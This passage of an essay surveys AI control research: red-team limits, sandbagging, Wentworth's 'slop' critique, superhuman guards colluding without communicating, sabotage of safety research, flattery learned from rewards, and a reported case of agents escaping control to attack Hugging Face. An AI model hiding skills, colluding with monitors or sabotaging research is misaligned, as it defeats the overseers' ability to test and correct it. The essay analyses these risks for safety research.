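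The most ambitious use of the time is to have AIs do alignment research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* traces this idea to an OpenAI team that set out in 2023 to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who led that team with Ilya Sutskever and now leads a similar one at Anthropic, doesn't think anyone is ready to align a system smarter than people. He hopes to build one that matches people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it better than they would. He calls this a "much easier" problem. Joe Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, has argued that automating this research will be crucial.

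If Leike is right, people only have to align AI systems roughly at their own level and be able to catch them in traps. They can then leave those systems to do the same for a superintelligence.

### Would anyone notice the end of the range?

A control test is informative only if the red team is at least as good as the model at finding attacks. If the model is better, the team may find nothing either because the safeguards are strong or because the team missed the attack the model would use. Developers can't tell these cases apart from the result, so they could end up with models too capable to control without any test showing it.

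The uneven abilities that make control possible also make it harder to notice when a model is more than moderately superhuman. A model might seem moderately superhuman on average but have become extraordinary at persuasion, perhaps as a side effect of training on something else. It could also hide a skill by sandbagging.

Control researchers admit that the tests require a lot of judgement. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, Josh Clymer says he used to imagine the process as a "magical box". Developers would put in a red team, some safeguards and enough computing power, and get out a reliable limit on the risk. He gave up this view after finding that each step involved many assumptions, including assumptions about how the testers had chosen the simple tasks that stood in for real ones.

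Developers can compensate by giving the red team more time than the model, more people, help from other AIs and full knowledge of the safeguards. If the team still can't get past the safeguards, there should be some margin for error. But no amount of time guarantees that a team will think of everything a more intelligent system might, so developers would have to stop while they still believed the team was ahead. That means giving up a model they could probably still control, which will be hard to defend to investors.

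Progress might also jump over the range, with one model too weak to be much use and the next uncontrollable. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that many researchers have become less worried about this, because AI has improved in smaller steps than some expected. Leike argues that developers can adapt their safeguards as the models change. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, says that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, partly because new models are so expensive to build. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time to learn from mistakes.

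Even if AI ability grows in small steps, the steps could come too quickly for developers to prepare. Suppose the controllable range covers three doublings of some measure of ability. If ability doubles every four months, developers have a year. If AIs take over most AI research and ability starts doubling every two weeks, they have six weeks. Neither case involves a sudden jump, but in the second, developers who needed three months to set up their safeguards would have only about half the time they need. Steady past progress is reassuring only if AIs don't greatly speed up their own development, yet the control plan is to use them to speed up research.

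### Is the main danger somewhere else?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, mostly accepts that control might work on early systems. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but objects that most of the danger of AI killing us comes from the superintelligence that follows.

In his story, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence. Although the AI isn't scheming, it produces "slop", an answer that looks fine at first glance but doesn't work. The researchers can't easily test it, because that would mean building a superintelligence and risking everyone's lives. They convince themselves they have the solution, go ahead, and find out too late that they were wrong.

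No tripwire would go off in this story, because nobody is trying to escape or deceive anyone. Asking the AI to check its own proposal might not help either. Wentworth expects it to be much easier to find an argument that persuades a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem. If the researchers reward answers they like, they may train the AI to flatter their favourite ideas.

An obvious reply is that people could test the AI on problems whose answers they can check. If it solves old puzzles in physics and biology, perhaps they can trust it on alignment. Wentworth answered, in the discussion under his essay, that one should expect a gap between how well an AI does on such problems and how well it does on alignment. Today's AIs do best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where checking is easy, and produce more slop as checking gets harder.

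*An AI-in-a-box success model* (2022), an earlier defence of boxed oracles, proposed limiting the questions to avoid the problem. People would make long-term plans themselves and ask the oracle only for technical help they could test quickly, such as a method for predicting share prices over short periods. The proposal explicitly ruled out asking the oracle how to create an aligned AI. This is a sensible precaution, but many advocates of control want an answer to that question most.

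Wentworth also doubts that methods developed for early AIs will carry over to later ones. He imagines a future AI whose written reasoning is as long as the records of an entire society. People could read only a tiny part of it, and some part would almost certainly discuss deception, even if the AI as a whole was harmless. The reasoning might also have little to do with what the AI actually brings about, just as a charity can produce many documents about reducing poverty and have quite different effects.

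How much this matters for control depends on the size of the later danger. One commenter on the essay supposed that early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% chance. The chance of surviving both would then be 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and removing the early danger would raise it to only 1%. The commenter still concluded that both control and alignment were worth billions of dollars.

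If the later danger is 50%, removing the early one raises the chance of survival from 45% to 50%, a much larger gain. But reducing the later danger to 40% instead would raise it to 54%. So even on fairly optimistic assumptions, much of the value of control depends on whether controlled AIs help with the later danger.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control at Redwood Research, called Wentworth's essay a reasonable account of the approach's limitations. He still thought control deserved something like 20% of all safety research, because a scheming AI that escaped or sabotaged research would make everything afterwards harder and might push developers into building uncontrollable systems they would otherwise have avoided. He also considered getting useful research out of a scheming AI to be part of control, though he admitted that most work so far had been about preventing sudden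 catastrophes. He thought control probably reduces risk even for "moderately superintelligent" systems, though he acknowledged that the term is vague.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Shlegeris thinks scheming by early AIs is a serious and difficult problem, while Wentworth thinks it is either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems.

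Some of Wentworth's readers worried instead that controlled AIs would speed up the development of superintelligence as much as they sped up safety research. Suppose people need 30 years to learn how to align a superintelligence and 20 to learn how to build one. If AIs make both kinds of research 30 times faster, alignment takes a year and superintelligence takes eight months. Superintelligence still comes first, and everyone has less time to react.

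Shlegeris replied that this argument counts against anything that gives developers more options, which doesn't make it wrong. A reader suggested that control might still favour safety, because a scheming AI would have more reason to sabotage safety research than capabilities research. Progress on capabilities is also easier to measure, so sabotage there would be easier to spot. Another reader doubted that an early AI would want to sabotage safety research, since an unaligned superintelligence might destroy that AI along with humanity. None of these replies removes the need for a pause, or at least for developers who put most of their AIs' effort into safety.

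Successful control could also make people complacent. If it prevents all the minor disasters, governments may see no reason to slow down until an AI is clever enough to cause a major one. This would be most likely if the safeguards prevented bad behaviour without the public noticing. If a tripwire caught a model trying to escape and the company published the evidence, people might become less complacent.

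### Do you need one superintelligence to restrain another?

If control works only while an AI is not much more capable than its overseers, people could try to keep up by using more capable overseers. A common fear is that eventually only a superintelligence can restrain a superintelligence.

The reply sets this limit because people may be unable to think of an AI's plan beforehand, or unable to recognise it even while it is happening. A chess player may see that she is losing to a move she could never have found. Similarly, people can guard against plans they would never have invented if they can recognise an attack in time. Otherwise, they need a superhuman guard to recognise it for them.

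But a superhuman guard is another dangerous AI. If the guards and the original AI can cooperate, they may be able to take over, which none of them could do alone. Separating them might not be enough, because AIs with similar training may settle on the same plan without communicating. And people who can't follow the original AI's plans would have just as much trouble spotting a conspiracy between it and its guards.

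Control is more likely to work if people have AI monitors that they can trust and that are only slightly less capable than the AI they watch. There can be many monitors, and they can take longer over each decision and know things that the other AI doesn't. Some might be superhuman at a single task, such as finding faults in software, and ordinary at everything else. This is close to the chain of trap-setters that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, and it also requires people to first be confident in the motives of at least one AI more capable than they are. They therefore need some success at alignment before they can use control on anything much stronger.

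Redwood Research also expects that wildly superintelligent systems can't be made safe without alignment or some other approach that relies on more than restricting what they can do. Advocates of control therefore see it as a way to postpone the objection that a superintelligence would see through any trap.

### How much of the range was left in 2026?

By 2026 the field had its own conference, which Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* describes. Attendees played AI agents, trying to complete secret tasks while catching everyone else at theirs. According to the article, the interest in control rests on a dark assumption that companies will release increasingly capable models whether or not they are aligned.

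Some people thought the time for this kind of safeguard might be nearly over. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within a year there would be AIs much better than people at almost everything. People would then have "very little chance of competing with them or controlling them". Patel, the interviewer, put Christiano's estimate at one in three for a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed down.

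On that view, a developer who spends three months setting up safeguards may be using a quarter or more of the time available. In a series of public lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said that people should probably slow down immediately so that they would have the security and governance to stop later if they needed to. He was particularly worried about pausing in the middle of rapid progress. If a company decided that its latest system was too dangerous to use, someone might steal it, or the methods for building it, and run it without safeguards. A developer can stay within the controllable range only if it can also keep its models secure.

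AI as Normal Technology argued, with cautious optimism, that control could keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invested enough in it. They would have to fund research into better methods, turn existing methods into usable tools, and change companies so that their staff use them. The length of the range therefore depends partly on their choices, at least for now. On this account, OpenAI could have used existing methods to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it lost control of them, so the range could also be shorter in practice than any estimate of AI's abilities would suggest.
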